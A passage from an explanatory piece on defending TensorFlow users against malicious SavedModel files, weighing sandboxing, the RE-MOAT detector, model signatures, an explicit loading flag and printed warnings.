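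None of these questions would stop a graph that exploits a memory bug in a permitted op, because the attacker's instructions would run in the same process as the check. TensorFlow could deal with this by running a stranger's graph in a separate process and having the operating system refuse any unusual request. RE-MOAT, the detector from Digregorio and colleagues, detected all four attacks from *My model is malware to you*, which suggests that this could work.

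RE-MOAT only reports unusual behaviour, however, and TensorFlow would have to block that behaviour before it did any harm. The developers would need a version for each operating system, a way to give the process a GPU, and a list of normal behaviour for loading SavedModels as well as running them. This is a lot of work for a project that now mostly receives fixes. A separate package might be more realistic, although users would have to know about the danger to look for one.

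Signatures take less work, and Google already recommends them to model makers. A signature lets a user confirm that a model came from a particular maker and that nobody has changed it since. A hospital could use this to accept only models signed by its own research department. Google concedes that a signature doesn't show that the maker is honest, so it helps little with a stranger's model.

The easiest option is a clearer function call. TensorFlow could require users to write something like `allow_model_code=True` when they load a SavedModel, or at first just print a warning if they don't. This wouldn't block attacks, but it avoids the main objection to safe mode because it doesn't promise any protection. The survey gives some reason to expect an effect, since `safe_mode=False` worried many more people than `weights_only=False` did.

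A compulsory setting would break every existing script that loads a SavedModel, including those of companies that use only their own models. Many people would also copy the setting from an example without thinking. Siddiq's team found that the sample code on Hugging Face's model pages has no warning next to `trust_remote_code`. A printed warning would break almost nothing and would reach people who have never opened SECURITY.md, but TensorFlow would need to print it before loading the model, because loading runs the model's initialisation ops.
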